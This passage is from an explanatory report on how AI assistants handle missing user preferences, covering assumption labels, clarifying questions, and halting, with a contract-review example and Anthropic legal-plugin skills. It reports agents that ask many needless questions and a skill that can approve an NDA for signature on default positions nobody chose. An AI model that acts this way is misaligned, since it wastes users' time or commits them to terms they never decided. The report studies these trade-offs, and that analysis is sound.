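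The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help, each with two problems. If a participant declared a task finished too early, the researcher gave a hint pointing out what remained. Participants needed 13 hints with the fixed list, 10 when they could edit everything together, and 8 with the step-by-step version. Each assistant's tasks contained 72 problems in total, so the largest difference was about 7 percentage points, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.61). Participants felt more in control when they could edit, however. One said that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

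Later systems extend this idea. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent called Pista, which pauses at each step so the user can inspect and change it. Sessions with Pista revealed an average of 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 with an ordinary agent, but the count includes issues that the tool itself flagged. Participants completed a similar share of the work with each (53% and 50%).

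Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) report a clearer benefit in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*. Their assistant, Aporia, asks yes-or-no questions about how the software should behave and keeps the answers in an editable list. Fourteen programmers added features to a conference website, once with Aporia and once with Claude Code. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described who could see which information or who could review which paper. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code.

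The same study also counted rules in the code that participants did not mention at all, which are more like unnoticed silent assumptions. There were 1.7 of these per task with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Aporia works mainly by asking, so its results are better evidence about the value of a question and a lasting record than about labels.

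### Marks on uncertain facts

Researchers have done more work on marking claims that may be false, and the wording greatly affects how much people rely on them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". According to Villavicencio, Pan and Wang in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and that an impersonal version was less effective.

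Villavicencio and colleagues used a similar task to compare levels of detail in showing a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty as one overall score, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

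None of the marks significantly changed accuracy, which was 66% without them and 62–65% with them. People rejected about 48% of wrong answers without marks and 43–48% with them. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The researchers suggest that the marks may have failed partly because models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

Marks seem to help more when they point to real problems. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 30 programmers corrected AI-written code with two kinds of highlighting and with none. The first kind marked words the model had given a low probability, and it often picked out correct code and missed errors. The second marked words that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed in the same code, and it led to faster work and more targeted edits.

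A new assistant does not have six people's corrections of the same draft, but a developer with many customers could record which defaults customers often change and label those most prominently. This might work better than basing the labels on the model's reported confidence.

### Whether people stop reading frequent labels

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) found an average of 3.8 silent assumptions in the code written for each of 180 short programming tasks. At that rate, an assistant that labelled every assumption would give somebody who requests ten pieces of code a day 38 labels to read. It would also miss some assumptions, and users may think the labels are complete. Wu's best open-source setup scored 0.66 out of 1 at identifying the same decisions as the reference list.

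People already complain about smaller numbers of assumptions and requirements. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, participants felt significantly more overloaded when they saw all the editable assumptions together than they did with the baseline. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study was glad to have the requirements but predicted checking only some of them because there were so many.

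A conspicuous warning may also keep people careful only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks had obvious defects that failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants who met a silent defect immediately afterwards caught it in 12 of 24 cases. If a correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. However, the second figure comes from six people, and the study found no overall difference between silent defects that came before and after an obvious one.

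The same experiment provides the best evidence that attention need not decline with every task. Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Occasionally telling users which wrong defaults they missed might improve their attention more than a brighter label would.

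None of this evidence properly measures habituation, because the sessions lasted a few hours at most and users did not see the labels repeatedly over weeks. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) lists as an open question how much an agent can tell its users before the load impairs their judgement.

### Whether a marked draft still anchors the reader

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one sees. An employee who would have chosen two years might accept three because that figure is in the draft, even if it is labelled as a guess.

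The most relevant evidence concerns numerical estimates. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people made such estimates with advice from an AI model, and fewer of them adopted its figure almost unchanged when the advice carried a disclaimer or highlighted uncertain parts. Such labels can therefore reduce reliance on a suggested number, though according to the paper these results may not carry over to other tasks.

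A draft can also anchor people to its overall structure, which is harder to label. Leth describes tightening the details of an AI-written plan while keeping the structure the model first gave it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), a study of marketing and sales staff, found that people objected more often to explicit mistakes in an analysis than to omissions. Nobody listed the variables that the AI should have added to a sales forecast. A label on the secrecy period may prompt the employee to reconsider its length, but not to ask whether the agreement should exclude some kinds of information.

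On the other hand, a draft helps people find out what they want. Several participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study preferred to see a result before changing any assumptions, and some users of Magentic-UI changed their goals after seeing partial results. A person who accepts a draft's assumption of three years may have been anchored by it, or may have had no view before reading it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask some people for their preference before showing them the draft.

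### Whether a label replaces checking

A label can make readers aware that they need to check the output, but it can also make them feel that somebody already has. Marks on each reasoning step had something like the second effect in Villavicencio and colleagues' study, where the chance that a participant opened a link fell from 56% to 32% and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. The higher confidence of people who missed errors with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface fits this pattern. A Pista user likewise said that trusting the agent more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

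Less checking does not always make people less accurate. Accuracy in the medical study was about the same with step-level marks (65%) as without them (66%), so the searches people skipped may not have helped much. A record of assumptions can also encourage checking. Kasibatla and colleagues saw programmers return to Aporia's list while they waited for the code, restating each decision in their own words. But the programmers had made those decisions themselves, whereas the contract assistant's employee receives a decision the assistant has already made.

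These studies measured participants' confidence and checking, but not whom they held responsible for mistakes, which could matter a great deal inside a company. If the assistant writes "please confirm with the finance director" and the employee forwards the draft to the supplier anyway, the developer avoids blame because of the label, but the company still suffers the error.

### Whether labels reduce trust in correct work

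A vague admission of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", could make people distrust everything near it because it doesn't identify which part is doubtful. In the medical study, people accepted 83% of correct answers when the answers had no uncertainty marks and 77% when they had a single overall uncertainty score, although the effect of correctness on acceptance did not differ significantly between the groups.

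More specific information seems to damage trust less and may even increase it where it is deserved. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 90 people, on statements about visits to a website. One group could hover over a figure to see the steps that produced it, another saw the computer code, and a third got no explanation. In the first experiment, where every statement was correct, people who could see the steps rated the statements as more accurate than people with no explanation did. In the second, where some statements were wrong, they rated the wrong ones as less accurate than either of the other groups did.

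This is how a good label should work, though the participants only rated accuracy and did not have to correct anything. Law and colleagues note a similar pattern for web sources. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), clickable sources made people more willing to rely on correct answers and less willing to rely on wrong ones. The small gain in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study also came from correct answers.

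A label that marks only the secrecy clause as uncertain should therefore leave the employee more willing to accept the other changes than a general warning would.

### Whether placeholders reach clients or courts

A user could send a supplier, a client or a judge work that still contains an unfilled blank or a bracketed tag. All the experiments above ended when participants handed their work to the researchers, so they did not measure how often this happens. People readily submitted defective code, which suggests that a final human read-through is not a dependable safeguard.

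A placeholder is easier to catch than a plausible default. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily dealt with defects that made a visible check fail, but missed most of those that didn't. However, they had to get the checks to pass before moving on, so the study better supports software that blocks unfinished work than a label that users can ignore. If the contract software refuses to export a document with a blank secrecy period, the remaining danger is that the employee types "three" just to get past the block.

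### What people like and what they do

People generally like to see assumptions, but liking them is a poor predictor of catching wrong ones. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments, participants praised the assumption list but caught no more wrong answers with it. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, participants who could edit assumptions said that this made verification easier, but they did not need significantly fewer hints. People were about as confident in their own review when they missed a silent defect as when they caught one.

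The developers in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), however, ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the least important of the agent's features, because they preferred to review the code. The number of wrong defaults people correct is a better guide for designers than stated preferences. A designer who relied on preferences might remove explanations that some users need because of this ranking, or add labels that change nothing because users praised assumption lists.

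Whether labels affect continued use is less clear. Pista's users found it more helpful than the ordinary agent, and nine of Aporia's fourteen users said its questions raised things they had not considered. But each person used the system for less than an hour, in a paid study, so these results don't show whether people would stop using it after seeing many labels.

### People who cannot judge the assumption

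Skill makes a large difference to how many errors people catch. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people who often delegate work do not seem to become better at checking it.

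Virk and Liu studied ten marketing and sales professionals with even less technical background, none of whom had professional experience of programming or data science. They read plain-language accounts of an AI model's analysis of sales data. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. The participants still missed critical flaws, including several that required no technical knowledge to spot.

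A second survey, of 18 people, tested two ways of presenting the same kind of analysis. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people in the first survey, who read ordinary paragraphs, noticed this mistake. In the second survey, eight of nine noticed it when the text set out each step separately, but only four of nine did when the text also gave two alternatives for every step. The people who saw alternatives still found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks. The alternatives were often too technical for readers to evaluate, which may explain why fewer people noticed the simple pricing mistake when the text included them.

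A label should offer an alternative only if the reader can understand the choice. "Three years instead of five" is easy to understand. A list of three possible liability formulas may only distract a purchasing employee from the fact that the assistant chose one.

For missing preferences, though, the expert is whoever holds the preference. People need no technical skill to know whether their own family lives in Washington State, so studies of coding and medical errors may underestimate how much a label helps someone who knows the answer. They may overestimate how much it helps the purchasing employee, who can understand "three years" without knowing what the company accepts. That employee needs to pass the label on to the finance director, and none of these experiments tested whether people do that.

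### How many more errors people notice

The table gives the share of errors that people caught in the studies that allow a rough comparison. The figures for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and for Kazemitabaar and colleagues are calculated from their published results.

| Study | What the researchers added | Caught without it | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | List of requirements and assumptions, with links | 54% | 54% |
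| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Ability to edit stated assumptions | 82% | 86–89% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncertainty marks | 48% | 43–48% |
| Virk and Liu, one simple flaw | Separate steps | 50% | 89% |
| Virk and Liu, the same flaw | Separate steps and alternatives | 50% | 44% |

A reasonable planning assumption for an ordinary label is a gain of zero to 10 percentage points. The gain could reach nearly 40 points for a simple, clearly presented choice that the reader can judge, but that figure comes from one flaw and fewer than 20 people. The studies are also too small to rule out a modest loss.

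The earlier example assumed that a label raises the chance of noticing an error from 30% to 70%, which now looks optimistic. If the chance rises only to 40%, and an unnoticed error wastes 30 minutes, a labelled assumption loses 5.4 minutes on average, more than the 4.8 minutes lost with an unlabelled one. If an unnoticed error wastes 300 minutes, the label reduces the average loss from 42.6 minutes to 37.8, but a 5-minute question is far better than either.

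*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures. The largest unknowns about labels that mark an assumed preference are what effect the label has by itself, what effect it has after months of use, and how often readers who cannot judge the assumption find someone who can.

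## Asking: what to ask, when and how often

With a question, unlike a label, the assistant asks the user directly for the missing preference. Experiments with coding agents show that asking can recover much of what an incomplete request loses, though how much depends on what the agent asks and whether the user knows the answer.

### How much asking improves the work

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) compared complete, incomplete and interactive versions of the same software tasks. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects that annotators had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o condensed each report into a vague summary that left out details such as error messages and code.

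Agents then tried to fix the problems under three conditions. In the first, they received the complete report. In the second, they received only the summary and could not ask questions. In the third, they received the summary and had to question a simulated user. This user was a second copy of GPT-4o that had the complete report and replied that it didn't have the information if a question went beyond the report. The projects' own tests determined whether a fix worked.

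All six models fixed significantly more problems when they asked, though significantly fewer than when they had the complete report. Asking raised the number of fixes by up to 74%, which would take a model from 23 fixes per hundred tasks to 40. When they asked, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of the success rate they had with complete reports, while Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 61%, because it fixed many more problems than Sonnet 3.5 with the complete report but about as many when it had to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training has focused on finishing tasks and neglected the use of what users say along the way.

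These figures probably overstate what asking gains in practice. The agents' instructions stated that details were missing and that the user had them. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which a real user often would not, and most models did better on the tasks where they asked about this. The summaries were vaguer than most real incomplete reports. The missing details were mostly facts the user already had, such as an error message, rather than preferences the user might have to ask somebody else about.

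In a second experiment, the agents decided for themselves whether to ask. Each agent received either a complete report or a summary, and the researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The table gives percentages for the mildest and strongest instructions, counting only questions asked in the first three turns.

| Model | Summaries with no question, mild | Summaries with no question, strong | Complete reports with a question, mild | Complete reports with a question, strong |
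|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31 | 94 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 6 | 46 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask less. Qwen never asked. A designer who adds "ask if anything is unclear" to an assistant's instructions therefore needs to check how this affects that particular model.

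### Separating the decision to ask from the work

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had a second agent decide whether to ask. It watched for missing information while the first agent explored and edited the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair fixed 69.4% of the problems in incomplete versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 70.8% for an agent given the complete report. The baselines included a single agent that had to check for gaps at every turn and one told outright to ask because the report was incomplete.

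| Arrangement | Problems fixed |
|---|---|
| Incomplete report, no questions | 54.8% |
| Incomplete report, one agent that decides whether to ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete report, separate agent that decides whether to ask | 69.4% |
| Incomplete report, one agent that has to ask | 70.4% |
| Complete report | 70.8% |

The single agent that was required to ask did at least as well as the pair, so the second agent helped mostly by recognising, without a hint, that asking was worthwhile. Every report in the test was incomplete, so always asking did no harm there, but an agent that always asked would ask many unnecessary questions in ordinary work.

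The pair was more selective, asking mostly on the tasks where questions were needed. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post on the study, it asked on 68.8% of tasks, with about three questions each time. Where it did not ask, it fixed 76.9% of the problems, and the agent that could not ask fixed 77.6%, apparently on the same tasks. If so, the agent that could not ask must have fixed only about 44% of the problems where the pair did ask, while the pair fixed 66% of them.

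With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the pair also fixed 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions. Kimi may have needed more help to reach the same result, so the extra questions were not necessarily useless. They would still take up employees' time if a company's staff had to answer them.

### Looking first, then asking what matters

An assistant should look for the answer before asking for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only for what they could not find there. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the text of the task before and after the answers to estimate how much each model learned. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 learned almost as much from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from about six. DeepSeek asked straight away, and in one case asked the user to explain code that it could have opened itself.

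In the contract case, the places to look include the company's records and the rest of the supplier's agreement. Asking about the secrecy period in clause 4 is pointless if clause 12 lets the company end the obligation at any time.

The next step is to drop any question whose answer would not change the result, because it has no value of information. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this to programming by collecting possible questions about a request and keeping those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With four different models and a limit of five questions, it scored higher than the method from *Ask or Assume?* on a combined measure of asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

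Matsnev's instructions to shopping and household agents include a simpler test. When a goal leaves something open, the agent has to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. An employee would probably accept margin comments in any reasonable style, but not just any reasonable liability clause.

Filtering questions can go wrong, as *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) found with agents that turn written engineering briefs into designs for mechanical parts. When the researchers allowed questions, the main agent corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that had left nothing out. They then limited it to questions about items it had tagged as assumed. The unnecessary questions stopped, but three correct results were lost because the agent did not ask about the items it had tagged. The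 paper suggests that ordinary software could require an answer for every assumption that would change the design, but nobody has tested this, and it might bring back the unnecessary questions.

Agents can also ask about the obvious part of a preference and miss the rest. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test based on business requests, agents asked more about stated business rules than about how to read the data or calculate the quantities. A contract assistant could likewise ask whether the company accepts a three-year term but not when it begins. If the term restarts with each document the supplier discloses, the company could remain bound for much longer.

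### Wording the question

*ClarEval* (2026) gives three responses to a vague request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in ascending or descending order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to ask about order. CodeLlama sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking. GPT-5 Coder's response is the best of the three because it proposes an interpretation and offers the user a specific choice.

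A question can also be too specific. DeepSeek's questions in *Ambig-SWE* were often about code details that the user did not know, which wasted a turn. Llama's were often too general, such as whether there were any known workarounds. The better questions were about what the user had seen go wrong.

For the supplier's agreement, the assistant might write:

> I found no company policy or earlier agreement that settles these two terms.
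>
> 1. Clause 4 binds the company to secrecy for five years. I suggest proposing three, which is a common figure. Would the company accept five, or does it need two or less?
> 2. Clause 9 makes the company liable without limit for a leak. I suggest asking for a cap. Would the company sign without one?
>
> If you are not sure, who can decide? Do your answers apply only to this supplier, or also to future agreements?

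The message states what each clause does, so the employee can answer without opening the agreement. It offers alternatives, recommends one and explains why. It also makes "I don't know" an acceptable answer, because an employee who wants to get on with the purchase may otherwise guess.

Asking the two questions together saves an interruption, since the person will probably have to consult the same colleague about both. But a long list of unrelated questions would be tiresome, so the number should depend on how much is at stake. Anthropic's *demand-intake*, a skill that collects information before Claude writes a demand letter, always includes eight core questions and adds questions about strategy only if the matter is important or the user asks for the full version.

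The last question in the message determines how the assistant saves the answer. A useful record includes the limit, who set it, the date and whether it covers other suppliers.

### Four times to ask

In a set-up interview, held before the first agreement arrives, the equipment maker's lawyer or finance director could settle the usual secrecy period, the liability cap and the acceptable courts in one sitting. The purchasing employee would then never have to answer questions about them. But the interview cannot cover decisions that depend on the particular supplier, and it will include some questions that no agreement ever raises.

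Before changing anything, the assistant can read the agreement, find the gaps and ask about them in one message. This is the best time to ask about a preference that affects the whole job. For example, if the company would rather use its own standard agreement than edit the supplier's, a mark-up of the supplier's version would be useless.

Other gaps only become visible during the work. Halfway through, the assistant may discover that the liability clause refers to an insurance policy, and need to know whether the company has a preferred minimum cover. Asking then makes the question precise, but each question interrupts the principal, and a late answer may undo finished work. In *Ask or Assume?*, the single agent that decided for itself asked 44% of its questions late in the task, while the more successful pair asked 42% early and 43% in the middle. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead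 of Guess* treats late questions as a sign that the agent had committed itself before noticing the gap. This is plausible, but the two arrangements in *Ask or Assume?* also differed in how they detected gaps, so the study did not isolate the effect of timing.

Finally, the assistant can ask its question in a labelled draft, with a note beside clause 4 asking whether three years is right. The assistant can write a draft quickly, but the employee has to spend time reading it, so a draft is a poor way to ask a question whose answer could require a completely different document.

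Revising a draft can also introduce new mistakes. Scale Labs tested coding agents with users who revealed their requirements over several turns. The best models solved about half of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, but only a quarter in the interactive version, partly because they forgot earlier requirements. After each correction, the contract assistant should check the entire mark-up against all the answers so far.

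For the equipment maker, the combination that takes the least effort is probably an interview about the recurring terms and one grouped message about whatever an unusual agreement adds. The assistant can then leave details of wording for the equipment maker to correct in the draft.

### The set-up interview in Anthropic's legal plugins

Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) introduced twelve legal plugins, each of which begins with a short set-up interview. The interview for commercial contracts takes about ten minutes, according to the *Commercial Counsel Plugin* description. *How Anthropic's Open‑Source Claude Skills Bring Law Firms Into the AI Era*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, gives 10–15 minutes for the plugins generally.

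Early on, Claude asks whether the team mainly buys, sells or does both, because the answer reverses nearly every position on issues such as liability and termination. It then asks about the team's positions, who approves exceptions and what kind of document makes the lawyers groan when it arrives. The last question is useful because a lawyer can describe an irritating contract more readily than a general attitude to risk.

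Anthropic's *cold-start-interview* has Claude also request five to ten recently signed agreements, or preferably twenty. Claude extracts the positions the team actually took and notes where they differ from the stated ones. It saves the result as a plain-English profile, in the lawyer's own words where possible. The other skills read this profile before they start. If somebody repeats the interview, Claude shows the changes before overwriting the old profile.

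Agnostic Skills for Legal's *Commercial Contracts House Setup* offers a choice between a two-minute interview and a fifteen-minute one. In Agnostic Skills for Legal's equivalent for product lawyers, the short version records the user's role, the type of business, the relevant regulation and the people who handle difficult cases, with "rough defaults for the rest". The short version is a sensible way to start work the same day, but only the full version compares the answers with past documents, which is the best check on whether they are right.

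#### Comparing what people say with what they sign

Suppose the equipment maker's lawyer says the company never accepts more than two years of secrecy, but four of its last ten agreements run for three years. Two years may be an opening offer that the company expects to raise. The four agreements may be exceptions for important suppliers, or may predate a change of policy, or nobody may have checked them. Each explanation calls for a different entry in the profile, so Claude should ask which applies.

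Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Neither is reliable enough here to override the other. The lawyer may describe how the company ought to behave rather than how it does, and the signed agreements leave out negotiations that failed. If the company walked away from every supplier that refused a liability cap, the agreements in the folder may show the cap only as an undisputed term, even though it is the company's firmest position.

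A small sample of agreements can easily miss exceptions. If the company makes an exception in 10% of its agreements, a random sample of five has a 59% chance of containing none (0.9⁵). The chance falls to 35% with ten agreements and 12% with twenty, which supports Anthropic's request for twenty. A sample that the lawyer picks by hand may be less informative than a random one, since people tend to choose documents they are proud of.

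#### Keeping the profile current

Anthropic's plugin also collects preferences after the interview. Once a week, an agent looks for newly signed agreements that depart from the profile and asks the lawyer to record the reason while they still remember it. Another agent proposes a change to the profile when the team has overridden its position on a clause at least five times in twelve months. The recorded reasons make the second agent more useful because they help show whether the overrides share an explanation, which would suggest a new policy, or are unrelated exceptions.

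The significance of a fixed count of five depends on how many agreements a company signs. If a firm signs a hundred a year, five is only 5% of them, and the old position may still be right. If it signs six, the profile would be wrong for almost the whole year before anyone proposed changing it. A designer could instead use a proportion, with a minimum number of cases.

Coding assistants have the same problem with saved answers. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* is a benchmark for assistants that reuse clarifications from earlier sessions. One reader commented that such a memory would be more useful than a better model, but that preferences change as the code develops and "stale memory is worse than no memory". Dating each saved answer would at least let the assistant ask again about old ones.

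### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best data from real use. In the 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions it analysed, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that discussed the findings, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

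Anthropic also had Claude classify why it had stopped. The main reasons were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first and third reasons, which together make up about half of the stops, are the most likely to involve a missing preference. Diagnostic information is a matter of fact, and access and approval are closer to permissions. An agent that asks often is therefore not necessarily good at eliciting preferences.

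Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, that some of its questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting work, could affect the rate. The data also don't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. A question might have prevented some of these, though others would have been corrections of plain mistakes.

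More experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. They seem to prefer stepping in when something looks wrong. An assistant can make this easier by showing which decision it is about to make, so that users who care can state a preference and the rest don't have to answer a question.

### People who do not yet know what they want

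Some preferences do not exist until somebody asks about them. Psychologists call these constructed preferences, because people work them out while answering, and the answer depends on the method they use. For example, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets. Many chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize, so the two ways of asking produced opposite preferences.

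The purchasing employee may never have thought about secrecy periods. If the assistant asks for a maximum, the employee might say two years because it sounds prudent, then happily accept five on learning that the supplier's documents are of no use after the purchase. The assistant may do better to ask something the employee can judge from experience, such as how long the company could realistically keep track of the documents, and then propose a period that fits the answer.

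A draft also helps, since people can discover an objection by reading it. In Anthropic's data, 5% of users' interruptions were to change the requirements mid-task. An answer given before the work starts is therefore provisional, and the assistant should make it easy to change without treating the user as inconsistent.

### Questions that steer the answer

People infer what is normal from the options they are given. Three years looks moderate when the assistant offers two, three or five, but strict when it offers three, five or seven. The recommendation adds to this effect, because defaults have more influence when people take them as advice. An employee who answers "yes, three" may therefore reveal little more about their preferences than one who doesn't answer.

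Designers can measure the effect by varying the recommended option at random among users in similar companies. If 70% choose three years when the assistant recommends it and only 40% do when it recommends two, the recommendation is determining many users' choices. For a low-stakes choice this hardly matters, and the recommendation saves effort. For a standing policy, the assistant could first ask for the company's own view and offer a recommendation only if the company has none.

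### What a question costs the user

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke interrupted people who were answering emails in a simulated office job. The interrupted participants finished the emails faster, with no measurable loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. A company that measured only output might conclude that an assistant's questions do no harm.

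The assistant can reduce the burden of its questions by saving them for a natural break. It should ask sooner only if waiting would waste work or let a harmful action go ahead. People also tolerate some questions more readily than others. In the user study for *Curiosity by Design* (2025), participants preferred the questions of a coding assistant trained to clarify requests over those of an ordinary model. That assistant first classifies a request as clear or unclear, and asks questions only if it is unclear.

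However, people who prefer one set of questions to another may still rather have an immediate answer than be asked anything. A company could find out whether employees welcome the contract assistant's questions by measuring how many they answer, how long they take to answer and how often they reply "just use your judgement". That reply may mean that the employee has no preference, in which case the assistant can proceed on a labelled default, or that the assistant has asked the wrong person.

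## Halting until the preferences are set

When nobody answers a question, or the person who answers is not entitled to decide, an assistant may have to withhold some of the work. Halting is the most disruptive response, so a designer needs a good reason for it.

One reason to halt is that no default would be safe for everyone who uses the assistant, as with the secrecy period. That alone might justify only a question or a label. The case for halting is much stronger if a wrong default would also be hard to notice or undo, as it is once the company has signed.

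A default assumption can also become a policy that nobody chose. If the equipment maker reviews a hundred agreements a year on the assumption that it accepts three years, it has in effect adopted a three-year limit. Every review uses the same assumption, so if that assumption has an 80% chance of being right, there is a 20% chance that the assistant used the wrong limit in all hundred reviews, rather than in about twenty of them. Anthropic says that the lawyer using its legal plugins is responsible for the legal positions in the work, but a lawyer can hardly take responsibility for a position they have never seen.

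### Anthropic's contract-review skill

*NDA Review*, the skill without default positions, is part of a set of legal plugins that Anthropic announced on May 12, 2026. It contains several kinds of halt, which differ in how much they withhold.

Claude first works out whether the company is buying or selling. In the contract case, the company is evaluating the supplier's product, so Claude needs the purchasing positions from the company's profile. If the profile lists the purchasing side as [Not configured], Anthropic tells Claude to stop and send the employee to the set-up interview, even if the sales positions are complete.

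If the playbook exists but does not cover a term, the halt can be much shorter. Claude names the term, such as the survival period (how long secrecy lasts after the agreement ends), and asks when it should count as green, yellow or red. It saves the answer in the profile and finishes the review. Because the answer is a general policy rather than a verdict on one clause, it is useful for later agreements, but a purchasing employee may find it harder to give.

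Claude also checks whether a confidentiality agreement contains more than its title suggests, such as a promise not to compete, an exclusivity clause or a transfer of intellectual property. Any of these makes the agreement yellow, even if its secrecy terms are ordinary.

The strictest rule forbids a green result when no lawyer has reviewed the company's positions, because only agreements with a green result can be signed without a lawyer's review. Claude explains this and offers a choice between completing the full interview with the company's commercial lawyer and sending the lawyer this agreement with a yellow result.

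If the user is not a lawyer, Claude pauses before signature even when the result is green. It points out that countersigning binds the company and asks whether the user has reviewed the agreement with a lawyer. If not, Claude writes a one-page brief for the lawyer, including what could go wrong and three questions to ask. It does not proceed without an explicit yes.

| What is missing | What Claude withholds | What the employee gets |
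|---|---|---|
| Any positions for the company's side | The whole review | Directions to the set-up interview |
| A position on one term | The rest of the review, until somebody answers | A question, then the finished review |
| A lawyer's review of the positions | A green result | A yellow result to take to a lawyer |
| A non-lawyer's confirmation that they have consulted a lawyer | The step from green to signature | A one-page brief for the lawyer |

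### Withholding only what nobody will review

Green and yellow results can rest on the same reading of the agreement. The difference is whether someone competent will review the agreement before it binds the company. The signature rule suggests more generally that an assistant can give provisional output to a person who will review it, but should withhold any result that people would rely on without review.

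The earlier example gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. If the agreement goes straight to signature, nobody will notice a wrong assumption in time. With an 80% chance that the assumption is right and 300 minutes lost to an unnoticed error, the average loss is 60 minutes. Suppose instead that a lawyer spends 15 minutes on the flagged terms, notices 90% of wrong assumptions and takes 10 minutes to correct each one. The average is then

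15 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 300) = 22.8 minutes

If an unnoticed error lost only 30 minutes, signing without review would lose 6 minutes on average, compared with 17.4 for the lawyer's review, so the rule would waste the lawyer's time.

In *triage-nda*, a skill from Anthropic's earlier legal plugin, Claude instead proceeds on "reasonable market-standard defaults" if there is no playbook. It says clearly that it is doing so and names "Default Standards" as the basis of its report. But it can still rate an NDA green, which means the NDA can be signed the same day without a lawyer. This is difficult to reconcile with the skill's statement that qualified lawyers should review all analysis before anyone relies on it.

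The supplier's agreement might well pass under the default standards. They allow secrecy to last two to five years after an agreement ends, so a five-year period would be acceptable. None of the listed criteria covers a cap on liability. The supplier's home courts would be acceptable if they are in an established commercial jurisdiction. If the other clauses were ordinary, Claude could approve the agreement with an accurate label, even though nobody at the company had decided any of the three questions. With *NDA Review*, a lawyer would see the agreement first.

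However, *NDA Review* sometimes withholds more than the principle requires. When the company has no purchasing positions, Claude could still look for hidden obligations and send the lawyer a list of the terms that need a decision. That list would apply no positions, so it would avoid applying the wrong side's positions just as stopping the whole review does. Other skills in the plugin do proceed and, according to *commercial legal*, a description of the plugin, flag for the user any output that relied on a default the company should adjust.

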